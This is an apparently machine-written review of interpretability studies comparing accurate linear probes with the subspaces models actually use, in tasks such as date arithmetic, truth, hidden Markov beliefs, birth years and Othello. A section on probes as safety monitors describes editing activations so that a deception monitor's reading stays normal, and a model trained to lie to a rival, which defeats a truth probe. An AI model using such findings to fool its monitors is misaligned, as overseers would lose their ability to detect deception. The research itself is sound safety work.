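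## Calendar dates and truth: accurate probes that the model does not rely on

A toy network can hold a readable quantity that has no effect on its output. Fadnavis and colleagues report the same thing in language models asked to count the days between two dates. Their main model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B, has 26 layers and a 2,304-dimensional residual stream. It answered 42% of their questions correctly.

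### Reading the date and removing it

The probe treats the year as a circle. For day *t*, it predicts $\sin(2\pi t/365)$ and $\cos(2\pi t/365)$ by ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. At layer 1 (counting from 0), its predictions had an R² of 0.98 on held-out prompts, and the reported peak was 0.996. But removing the probe's subspace at layer 1 lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

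Fadnavis and colleagues then searched the same layer for an equally small subspace whose removal does the most damage. They call this search DAS, although it trains the subspace by deletion instead of swaps, to make the correct answer as unlikely as possible. (The paper describes the search as minimizing the model's loss in the main text and pseudocode, but as maximizing it in the notation table. Only maximizing fits the damage they report.) Deleting two dimensions found this way cut accuracy from 42% to 4%, and deleting four cut it to 0%. Deleting four random dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average.

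Removing the subspace found by the search did similar damage in three other models. Accuracy fell from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B, while removing random subspaces lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. These tests did not remove the probe's subspace, so they repeat only half of the original result.

Fadnavis and colleagues repeated both halves on two other tasks in Gemma 2 2B, using few prompts. On 25 single-digit additions, the probe was perfectly accurate, but removing its subspace did not lower the model's accuracy, while removing the DAS subspace lowered it by 68 points. On 60 questions about moving along a number line, removing the probe's subspace raised the model's accuracy by 6 points, while removing the DAS subspace lowered it by 20 points, to zero.

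A date probe can also be accurate on a network that has learned nothing. In Pythia 1.4B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, the probe's R² was 0.956 before the first training step and 0.998 at the end. The names of the months can account for most of this. If a probe could read only the month, and always predicted the average position of that month's days on the circle, its R² would be about

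$$\left(\frac{\sin(\pi/12)}{\pi/12}\right)^2 \approx 0.977.$$

An untrained network already gives each month's name a different random vector, so a probe can tell the months apart.

### The angle between the two subspaces

The study's main measurement is the readout–mediator angle, the average angle between the probe's subspace and the DAS subspace, which it calls the mediator. The calculation uses principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The next is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the rows of $U_P$ and $U_M$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two *k*-dimensional subspaces, the average is

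$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos \sigma_i\big(U_P U_M^\top\big),$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the cosines of the principal angles.

To interpret this number, we need to know what angle two unrelated subspaces would have. Choose coordinates so that one subspace consists of the first *k* axes of a *d*-dimensional space. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/*d*, and the first *k* together average *k*/*d*. A random *k*-dimensional subspace contains *k* perpendicular vectors of this kind, which gives

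$$E\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{k^2}{d}, \qquad \text{or } \frac{k}{d} \text{ per angle}.$$

For rank 2 in 2,304 dimensions, the corresponding angle is $\arccos\sqrt{2/2304} \approx 88.3°$. The average angle is a few tenths of a degree larger, because this formula uses the average squared cosine.

Measured by angle, the probe's subspace is no closer to the DAS subspace than a random one would be. The angle between the probe and DAS subspaces was 88.3° at rank 2 and 87.9° at rank 4, where the random value is 87.6°. Probes for the month, the season or the day of the week gave similar results, as did nonlinear probes and probes at other layers.

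### Why the most readable direction can differ from the most damaging one

Fadnavis and colleagues argue that probes and causal searches should usually find different directions. Let the activations *x* have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, let *z* be the quantity to read, and let $c = E[xz]$. The best single direction for reading *z* is

$$u_P \propto \Sigma^{-1} c,$$

which depends only on how the activations vary, with each other and with *z*. The network's output *f* does not enter the formula.

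The most damaging direction does depend on *f*. Removing the part of *x* along a unit vector *u* changes the output by roughly $(u^\top x)(u^\top \nabla f)$. If the activations vary equally in all directions, and some further approximations hold, the direction with the largest average squared effect is the top eigenvector of

$$G = E\big[\nabla f\, \nabla f^\top\big],$$

which is the direction to which the output is most sensitive.

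A probe's direction can be perpendicular to the output's gradient. For example, a network might have two activations, $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = z/10$, where *z* has mean 0 and variance 1 and *n* is independent noise with variance 1. The network outputs $x_1$. The best linear probe for *z* is $10x_2$, which recovers *z* without error and ignores $x_1$. Its direction is (0, 10), while the output's gradient is always (1, 0). Removing $x_2$ therefore has no effect on the output, which still contains *z* through the noisier activation, $x_1$.

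The probe in this example needs a weight of 10 to read the small activation, and a strong enough penalty on large weights would push it towards $x_1$. The date result may partly reflect too weak a penalty, since Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found in *Pretty Linear Liars* that well-chosen regularization brings probes much closer to DAS directions. The date probe does seem to use directions along which the activations are unusually small. Its four-dimensional subspace held about 3% of the activations' length, compared with 4% for a random subspace.

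The argument shows that the two directions need not match, but not that they should be almost perpendicular. Training might also align them, because a model whose task requires the date has to be sensitive to some direction that encodes it.

### What an angle of 88 degrees can show

A space of 2,304 dimensions can contain 576 mutually perpendicular four-dimensional subspaces, and a network could use many of them. We can therefore infer little about whether the network uses a probe's subspace from finding that it is almost perpendicular to one important subspace. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two nearly perpendicular directions, one for the type of input and one for the task, that can both affect a model's output.

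The date study's own measurements show how poorly the angle predicts damage:

| Four-dimensional subspace | Mean angle to the DAS subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6° (expected) | 0.04 |
| Probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| LEACE, which erases linearly readable information | 86.8° | −1.0 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Directions of largest output gradient | 85.3° | 5.0 |
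| DAS | 0° | 42.0 |

The LEACE subspace and the directions of greatest variance are at almost the same angle to the DAS subspace. Removing the LEACE subspace slightly raised accuracy, while removing the directions of greatest variance lowered it by 18.5 points. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a small overlap with the DAS subspace limits the damage, but they assume that activations vary equally in all directions and that the output depends on nothing outside the DAS subspace. In Gemma, most of the variation between dates lies in about 12 directions, so a slight overlap with one of those can matter more than a large overlap with a direction along which activations hardly vary.

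They acknowledge that perpendicular subspaces can both affect the output, and they use ablation to tell a used subspace from an unused one, so the evidence against the probe is the 0.6-point loss. That evidence is incomplete because, according to the study's implementation notes, the removal applies at the position just before the answer. If so, the dates remained intact at earlier positions, where later attention heads could still read them.

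### The traced circuit

Fadnavis and colleagues also tried to work out how the model turns dates into a number of days, starting with its attention heads. For each head, they computed the attention score between every pair of days in the year, using average activations for each day, and then averaged the scores over all pairs the same number of days apart. A head whose score stands out at 30 days, for example, responds distinctively to dates about a month apart. Of Gemma's 208 heads, 24 stood out strongly at some offset. These offsets clustered around 30 and 61 days in both directions, or roughly one and two months, and none of the heads stood out at seven days. The same two offsets appeared in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

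In the next part of the proposed circuit, feed-forward layers 18 and 19 write more than expected into the probe's subspace, and feed-forward layers 20 to 25 do the same for the DAS subspace. Fadnavis and colleagues interpret this as a conversion from calendar position to duration. They also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), models that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features depend on the length of the month. One at layer 22 had an average activation of 0.86 for 31-day months, 0.18 for 30-day months and zero for February.

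The heads do contribute to the answers, since removing the ten strongest together lowered performance by 17.2 points, although removing any one of them had no effect. But a head with a monthly offset does not necessarily contribute. Removing the four earlier heads among those ten raised the model's loss by 0.455, while removing the six in layers 23 to 25 raised it by only 0.016. The study is also inconsistent about where these heads are. According to one appendix, no layer after 15 contains any, but another lists heads in layers 20 and 23 to 25 among the ten strongest. The ranking from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each head's effect on the answer, was almost uncorrelated with the offset scan's ranking (0.035).

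The scan also finds offsets in untrained networks. It flagged 133 heads in Pythia before training and 62 afterwards. But a measure of how closely the dates form a circle increased with training, from 0.002 to 0.063.

The evidence for the feed-forward conversion is weaker still. It comes from prompts for each of the 365 days of the year, not from pairs of dates whose difference the model had to find. The contribution to the DAS subspace peaks at layer 20, where it is 3.2 times the random expectation but only about 0.6% of what the layer adds to the residual stream. Removing month-sensitive features one at a time barely changed the loss in 14 of 15 cases. The study does not include a direct test, which would change an intermediate count of days and check that the answer changes by the same amount.

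### A computation or a fragile spot

A search for the most damaging subspace could find where the model computes durations, or it could find a place where any deletion puts the later layers in a state where they no longer work properly. Fadnavis and colleagues checked for general damage by removing the four DAS dimensions on 240 prompts unrelated to the calendar. Accuracy did not change on addition or counting, and fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about removing items from a larger number. The average loss was 3.3 points, and the loss on dates was 12.6 times as large.

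This control shows that the deletion does not simply break the model, but not that the subspace carries dates or durations. The search used only day-counting prompts, so it could have found a weak point specific to their wording. When Fadnavis and colleagues deleted the same subspace on differently worded date questions, accuracy fell by about half, from 17.5% to 8.5%.

The size of the damage suggests that the deletion hit a fragile spot. Removing all four dimensions raised the loss on the correct answer by 69 nats, so the answer's probability fell by a factor of $e^{69}$. By comparison, guessing evenly among 365 numbers gives a loss of $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$ nats, and guessing evenly among a million tokens gives 13.8. A model that had lost only the dates could still guess a number of days, but after the deletion none of the model's answers began with a whole number.

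Removing the four dimensions together also did much more damage than removing them one at a time, which raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.51 nats each, or 1.16 in total. Fadnavis and colleagues see this as evidence that the dimensions work as a unit. The same pattern would appear if the later layers stopped working once the disturbance passed some threshold. The DAS subspace holds about 19% of the activation's length, nearly five times as much as a random subspace, so the random controls disturbed the activation much less.

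Evidence about what the subspace contains is mixed. Its directions are closest to the embeddings of "January", "February" and "March", which suggests calendar content. But the SAE features closest to it at layer 1 respond to "is" and other forms of "to be". Its share of the activation is largest at the space after a month's name (13.0%) and at the final "is" (11.3%), and it is only about 5% at the month names. If the subspace carries a signal that a number should come next, deleting it would explain why the model stopped giving numbers.

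Repeated searches do not clearly find the same subspace. In Gemma, five four-dimensional searches found subspaces between 12° and 34° apart, which is close for such a large space. But in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, searches for eight and twelve dimensions did less damage (33 and 35 points) than the search for four (44 points). A larger subspace could have contained the four-dimensional one, so either the optimizer failed or there are several damaging subspaces.

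An interchange intervention would be a better test. For example, one could replace the DAS coordinates in the original question with those from a question whose first date is 30 days later. If the coordinates carry the date, the answer should fall by 30. The study does not include such a test within one model. The closest experiment transferred coordinates from Gemma to Qwen, where they restored only 2.9% of the lost accuracy, not significantly more than with shuffled dates.

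Even a successful swap would need controls, since random networks can pass some causal tests when the alignment map is flexible enough. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes several controls: comparing the result with a random subspace, checking that two subspaces each affect their own task and not the other's, and applying the subspace to new types of example. The date study makes the random comparison and finds that the subspace transfers partially to new wording. The study shows that Gemma's answers depend on the DAS subspace, but not that the model counts days there.

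### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found that the probe's direction does affect the model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. Using an existing method, they found a truth direction in layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve of 0.98). Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

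They then asked which SAE features give the direction its effect. An SAE approximates the activation as $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and $f_i$ is how active it is. For a probe with weights *w*, the reading is therefore

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

They first ranked the 16,384 features by $|w^\top d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how sensitive the gap between the model's "True" and "False" scores was to each feature, measured by the average size of the gradient. The two rankings shared only two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Two random rankings would share about 2.4 of their top 200.

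To test a set of features, they subtracted its contribution $\sum f_i d_i$ from the activation and let the model continue. Each set in this comparison had 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, chosen using alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
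| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

All the answers were still "True" or "False", so the model was still responding to the question. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading more than removing the features high in both rankings, but changed fewer answers. It changed fewer answers even though it disturbed the activations more, removing 13.9% of the activation's length, against 5.7% for the features high in both rankings.

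The alignment ranking ignores $f_i$, so it can put a rarely active feature near the top. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this with a learned mask, which they trained to reproduce the probe's reading from as few features as possible, taking each feature's activity into account. The mask shared only three of its 16 features with the alignment ranking, and removing all 16 changed almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction. The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. The model does use the truth direction, but the SAE directions most closely aligned with it are a poor guide to how the model uses it. Selecting features by high gradients alone was no better, since a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and may not predict the effect of removing a feature.

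Removing features did not make the model more honest. In one test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", and factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues take the one-sided pattern as a sign of a specific causal effect. The pattern arises partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the removal, which changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

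The method also depends on the SAE capturing the signal the probe uses. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it in another model, on a probe for code that cheats on its tests, the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing SAE features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones, so the features could not explain the probe, let alone the model's behaviour.

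### Probes as safety monitors

Some researchers hope to use linear probes to monitor models for deception as they run. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that such a monitor's readings could stay normal while the computation changes. To demonstrate this, they pushed Gemma's activations along the DAS subspace towards a date half a year away and adjusted the probe's directions to keep its reading correct. The DAS coordinates then matched those of a date 71 days from the true one, while the probe was wrong by only 5.7 days.

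The 71-day figure describes the coordinates, and the experiment does not report the model's answers. It therefore shows that someone with access to the activations can change one subspace without a probe on another detecting it, but not that the model would miscount. The probe is still somewhat sensitive to the DAS subspace, since deleting that subspace shifted the probe's reading by 16.7 days, compared with about 6 for a random deletion. The study's "deception monitor" predicted whether the model would give the correct number of days a relatively high probability, with 66% accuracy, and was not trained on deception.

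A monitor can work by reading a copy of the information that the model does not use, as long as that copy keeps changing along with the model's behaviour. The copy and the behaviour may stop changing together in situations that the monitor's designers did not test, or after further training. Ablation can show whether a direction matters to the model's answers, but a monitor also needs to be tested on the behaviour it is supposed to catch.

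Those tests are hard to interpret if the probe's training examples don't determine what it detects. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B on a game in which it should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. The trained model lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe for the expected answer would rank nearly every case backwards. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

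When Jayabahu added labelled conversations with the rival to the training data, the probe scored 1.000. The new probe also had about twice as many examples, which may have helped, but the truth was clearly still readable. Because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. The experiment does not test whether the model uses that copy to produce its response.

Checking a monitor only on honest behaviour can therefore miss serious failures. In another of Jayabahu's tests, on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes had perfect scores on held-out conversations with the ally. On the same conversations with the rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Tiwari and colleagues found a related problem when they varied the regularization of a different truth probe. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost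 completely, so one could not tell from accuracy which features the probe relied on.

Fadnavis and colleagues recommend reporting the readout–mediator angle alongside random ablation controls. The ablations are more useful, because the angle predicts damage poorly. The researchers also propose flagging errors by measuring how far an activation lies from the model's usual representations of dates. On 979 date questions, most of them from clinical texts, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.63. The spread of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.67 and can be computed without knowing the mechanism, though the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

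## Belief states and birth years: when a probe finds the direction the model uses

A linear probe can also find a direction that affects a model's output. In work from November 2026, Emneby and colleagues fitted three kinds of direction to the same activations. Ordinary least squares (OLS) probes only minimize prediction error, while ridge probes also penalize large weights. The third kind, DAS, was trained on interchange interventions. The OLS probes predicted best but had almost no effect on the output. The best ridge probes pointed in roughly the same direction as DAS and changed the output almost as well.

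### A process with known beliefs

The first test needs a network whose correct output is known for any internal state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model called Mess3. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Mess3 has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. In the version that Emneby and colleagues use, it stays in its current state with probability 0.90 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

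The best possible predictor tracks a belief, which is the probability of each state given the symbols so far. If the states start out equally likely, the belief after an A is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The process may then change state, so the probability of being in the first state becomes 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.674. If the next symbol is A, the belief in the first state rises to 0.975. If it is B, the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

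The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a linear projection of the final residual stream that closely reproduced this fractal, but they did not test whether changing the activations along that projection would change the network's predictions.

Emneby and colleagues ran the same network on every sequence of one to eight symbols (9,840 in all) and fitted probes to the exact beliefs. They then made the smallest edit that would move a probe's reading to a new belief, and compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with those the new belief implies.

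They took the activations from the final normalization step, after which the network only has to apply its output matrix. In Mess3, the probability of each symbol is also a simple function of the belief $b_i$ in the matching state:

$$p_i = \tfrac13 + 0.659\left(b_i - \tfrac13\right).$$

The belief and the prediction therefore contain the same information. A successful edit shows which plane the output matrix reads, but not whether that plane represents hidden states or just the prediction. It also doesn't show how earlier layers update the belief.

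### Birth years in Llama

The second test uses Llama-2-7B and the birth years of real people. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) had studied numeric properties like this one with partial least squares, which finds directions that vary together with the model's answers. In a larger Llama model, a few directions out of 5,120 could predict the answer, and editing along such directions changed it. Emneby and colleagues chose this task because a direction that steers the model was known to exist, so any failure to steer would be due to the probe.

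The model received 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", for people born between 1900 and 1999. The next digit is the decade, and the model's probabilities for the ten digits give an expected decade between 0 and 9. The probes predicted the person's true birth year from the layer 8 residual stream at the last token of the name.

To test a direction, the researchers took the activation for one person (the base) and replaced its value along that direction with the value from another person's activation (the source). If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, the expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source person's decade.

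### Why a probe without a penalty favours low-variance directions

The activations' principal components are uncorrelated with one another, so the weight a probe puts on each can be worked out separately. Let $z_j$ be example *j*'s coordinate along one of these directions and $f_j$ the quantity to predict, both with their means subtracted. With *n* examples and a ridge penalty λ, the probe chooses the weight *w* that minimizes

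$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j z_j(wz_j - f_j) + \lambda w = 0$. Dividing by *n* turns the sums into a variance and a covariance, so

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,f)}{\mathrm{var}(z) + \lambda/n}.$$

An OLS probe has λ = 0, so it divides the covariance by the variance alone. In a sample of size $n$, even a direction unrelated to *f* typically has a covariance with *f* of magnitude about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where σ is the standard deviation. Its OLS weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as the direction's variance shrinks.

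Suppose we have 10,000 examples, a target with variance 1, and two directions. The network uses the first, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the target. The second has almost no variance and a chance correlation of 0.01.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight at λ = 0 | Weight at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.449 |
| Unused | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |

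At λ = 0, the probe gets nearly all its accuracy from the direction the network uses, and including the unused direction raises R² only from 0.81 to 0.8101. But the unused direction has 99.8% of the squared weight, so the weight vector points almost entirely along it. Steering edits follow the weight vector. An edit that raises the OLS probe's reading by 1 therefore moves the activation by only 0.0045 along the used direction, while the equivalent edit for the ridge probe moves it by 2.23, about 500 times as far.

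As the ridge penalty λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the activations' covariance with the target, as in the first direction of partial least squares. A very large penalty therefore does not simply select the directions with the most variance. In Llama, the best ridge direction had little overlap with the top principal component, even though the variance along that component was about 6,700 times larger than along the ridge direction.

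### The three directions compared

The probe loss is the mean squared error of the predictions. DAS has no probe, so its entry is the error of a linear readout fitted on its subspace.

| Task | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
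| Birth years | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Birth years | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Birth years | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both tasks, the probe that predicted best was the worst at steering. The birth years were scaled to have variance 1, so the Llama losses correspond to an R² of 0.93 for OLS, 0.75 for ridge and 0.31 for DAS. The DAS direction therefore predicts the year rather poorly, even though it steers best.

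Part of the OLS probe's accuracy on Llama was overfitting. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples, it would explain about half the variance even if the targets were random numbers. When Emneby and colleagues tested the probes on a held-out fifth of the data, the OLS probe's loss was 0.38, worse than the ridge probe's 0.28. On held-out Mess3 sequences, the OLS probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe, but its direction still did not steer the model. Checking predictions on new data would therefore have revealed the problem in Llama but not in Mess3.

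The location of the OLS probe's weights is consistent with the derivation. In Mess3, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Variance that small may be only rounding error, perhaps from the normalization step. Emneby and colleagues also checked whether directions that have no effect individually might steer the output in combination. They ran DAS within the 100 highest-weighted OLS components in Llama and the top seven in Mess3, and found no direction that changed the output. Those components held over 99.9% of the squared weight in Mess3 but only 35% in Llama.

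Even the best directions gave only partial control of Llama. The OLS probe's intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no edit. If every swap had moved the expected decade the same fraction of the way to the source person's, losses of 7.1 and 6.4 would correspond to moving it 28% and 32% of the way. Other directions may still have carried the base person's birth year.

The average loss also doesn't show whether the edit transfers the source's year or merely erases the base's. If the model's expected decades varied as much as the true ones, an edit that made it always give the average decade would score about half of 13.7, or 6.9. Using real people's values makes such a collapse less likely. A more direct check would keep the base person fixed and vary the source. If the edit transfers the year, the model's answer should change with the source's year.

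### Choosing the penalty

Emneby and colleagues chose the successful ridge probes by intervention loss rather than accuracy. They fitted about a dozen probes with different penalties and kept the one with the lowest loss. Choosing by accuracy on the fitting data would always have selected λ = 0, because any penalty makes that accuracy worse. Because the selection already used causal evidence, the selected probe's success does not show that a ridge probe chosen in the usual way would steer the model.

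The agreement with DAS is still informative, because each candidate was fitted only to predict the target, and a dozen unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would almost never include one within 27° of the DAS direction. The derivation shows how OLS can go wrong but not why the network should use the directions that ridge favors, so it does not explain the agreement.

One possible reason is that training can bias the network in a similar way. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained small networks to output two hidden variables through a linear final layer. A linear readout recovered the variables perfectly whether or not training penalized large weights, but the variables accounted for 99% of the variance in the networks' features with the penalty and 78% without it. Reading a variable from a low-variance direction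 takes large weights, so a penalty favors networks that give the variable more variance. It is unknown whether this happened in Llama.

### Why the date probe missed

The date probe in the study by Fadnavis and colleagues was also a ridge probe, yet it was nearly perpendicular to their DAS subspace and removing it hardly mattered. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Birth years | Days between dates |
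|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Chosen by the effect of swaps | Fixed at 1 |
| Layer | Chosen by the effect of swaps | Chosen by probe accuracy |
| Quantity the probe reads | Birth year | Day of the year |
| Model's answer | Decade of that year | Difference between two dates |
| Test of the probe | Swap | Deletion |
| Goal of the DAS search | Produce the source's decade | Make the correct answer unlikely |

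The penalty is a plausible cause. Its effect depends on the size of λ/*n* relative to the variance along each direction. For Llama, λ/*n* was 10,000/8,000 = 1.25, about a third of the variance along the chosen direction. One of the date study's checks used 2,190 training prompts, which makes λ/*n* about 0.0005. A penalty this small would shrink the weight on a direction by less than 5% even if the variance along it were only 0.01, and the dozen or so directions that hold most of the variation between dates have a variance of roughly 15 each. The probe could therefore behave much like OLS.

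The date study's other results give this explanation mixed support. Removing the directions that separate the average activations of different groups of dates did as much damage as removing the directions of greatest variance. A more heavily penalized probe might have found a direction closer to these. But LEACE, which also uses the covariance between activations and the date, did no damage.

Deletion may have hidden a real role for the probe's subspace, because if the model holds several copies of the date, it can lose one and still answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed up to 256 of 768 directions in two small language models to erase a single property, but a newly fitted probe did no better than chance in only four of 16 cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same problem when probing for the language of a prompt. After ablation, the original probe often failed, but a retrained one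 was still more than 99.7% accurate. Removing four date directions could likewise leave the date readable and usable elsewhere in the model.

Deletion tests of probe subspaces have also given mixed results on other tasks. In *H-Probes* (2026), removing a probe's subspace from a 14-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on mathematical word problems by 5.5 points, while removing a random subspace lowered it by 2.7. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing a small probe subspace had almost no effect, while removing a random one of equal size caused a large drop. The second result could occur if the probe points along low-variance directions, because deleting those directions changes the activations very little.

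The tasks also differ: the birth-year probe and DAS both targeted the quantity that determines the answer, whereas the date probe targeted one of the inputs and the search for damage could find anything needed to produce the answer, including the directions used to write a number. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Its DAS subspace for addition overlapped the directions that produce digits about 42 times as much as a random subspace would. These directions made up only about a tenth of the subspace, but removing them nearly eliminated its control over the answer.

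The choice of layer may have widened the gap. Fadnavis and colleagues worked at layer 1, where the probe read dates well, but they estimated from gradients that the attention heads affected the answer most at layer 24.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers would first refit the date probe with a range of penalties and repeat the deletion. Redundancy could still hide a direction that the model uses, so the deciding experiment is to swap the probe's coordinates, as well as those of DAS, between questions whose first dates are 30 days apart. Researchers would repeat the swap for each penalty, at several layers and at the positions of the dates, and train a new DAS subspace on the same swaps. They would need separate questions for choosing the penalty and for the final test.

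If some penalty makes the swaps work and brings the probe close to the new DAS subspace, the original probe missed the direction the model uses because of how it was fitted. If swaps work only in the DAS subspace, the model uses the date through directions that a date probe does not find, as Fadnavis and colleagues argue. If swaps work in neither case, the model may not use the first date as a single linear variable at the places tested.

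DAS can be trained on swaps for calendar questions, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) did in Llama-3.1-8B with problems that add a number of months to a month or a number of days to a weekday. Eight-dimensional subspaces at layer 18 reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 93% for the starting month and 99% for the starting weekday. For ordinary addition, the same method reached only 62% for the first number, so failing to find such a subspace for day counting would not by itself show that the model does not use the date.

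## Othello boards, copied sequences and object counts: what a failed linear probe shows

A linear probe or a linear swap can fail because the network lacks the information, because the researcher looked for the wrong variable, or because the network stores the right variable in a form that no linear function can isolate. Researchers have found an example of the second in networks that predict board-game moves and of the third in networks that copy sequences. It is less clear why a probe did poorly on a network that counts objects in images.

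### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's input was only the names of the squares played, such as "A4". Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation does not explain this, because a network trained without any games that start with one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

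Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, and probes with a hidden layer did well, so they concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels instead. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe made almost no errors. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer:

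| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. For a square with a disc on it, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

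$$c = m\,p.$$

A linear probe cannot recover the colour from *m* and *p*, but a probe with a hidden layer can, as with the product of two bits worked out earlier. The nonlinear probe's success therefore does not show that the network computes absolute colour. The network can predict legal moves without it, because which moves are legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

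The linear colour probe's score fits this explanation. About 47% of squares are empty, and a linear probe can identify them. If its colour predictions for the occupied squares were no better than chance, it would be right on about 47 + 53/2 ≈ 74% of all squares. Nanda and colleagues measured 75%.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares published probe scores with a floor, the accuracy that simple facts about the input already allow. For Othello, these facts are which player placed each disc, ignoring later flips. They give an accuracy of 80% on black, white and empty, so the linear colour probe, at 75%, falls below the floor. The linear mine-and-yours probe reaches 99% against a floor of 81%, so it captures most of the effect of the flips. Garg computed the floor with nonlinear as well as linear decoders, so a linear probe that falls below it does not show that the activations contain less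 information than the list of moves.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal representation of the board by editing single squares. They used gradient descent to change the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different disc, starting at a middle layer and repeating the edit at every later one. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missed legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

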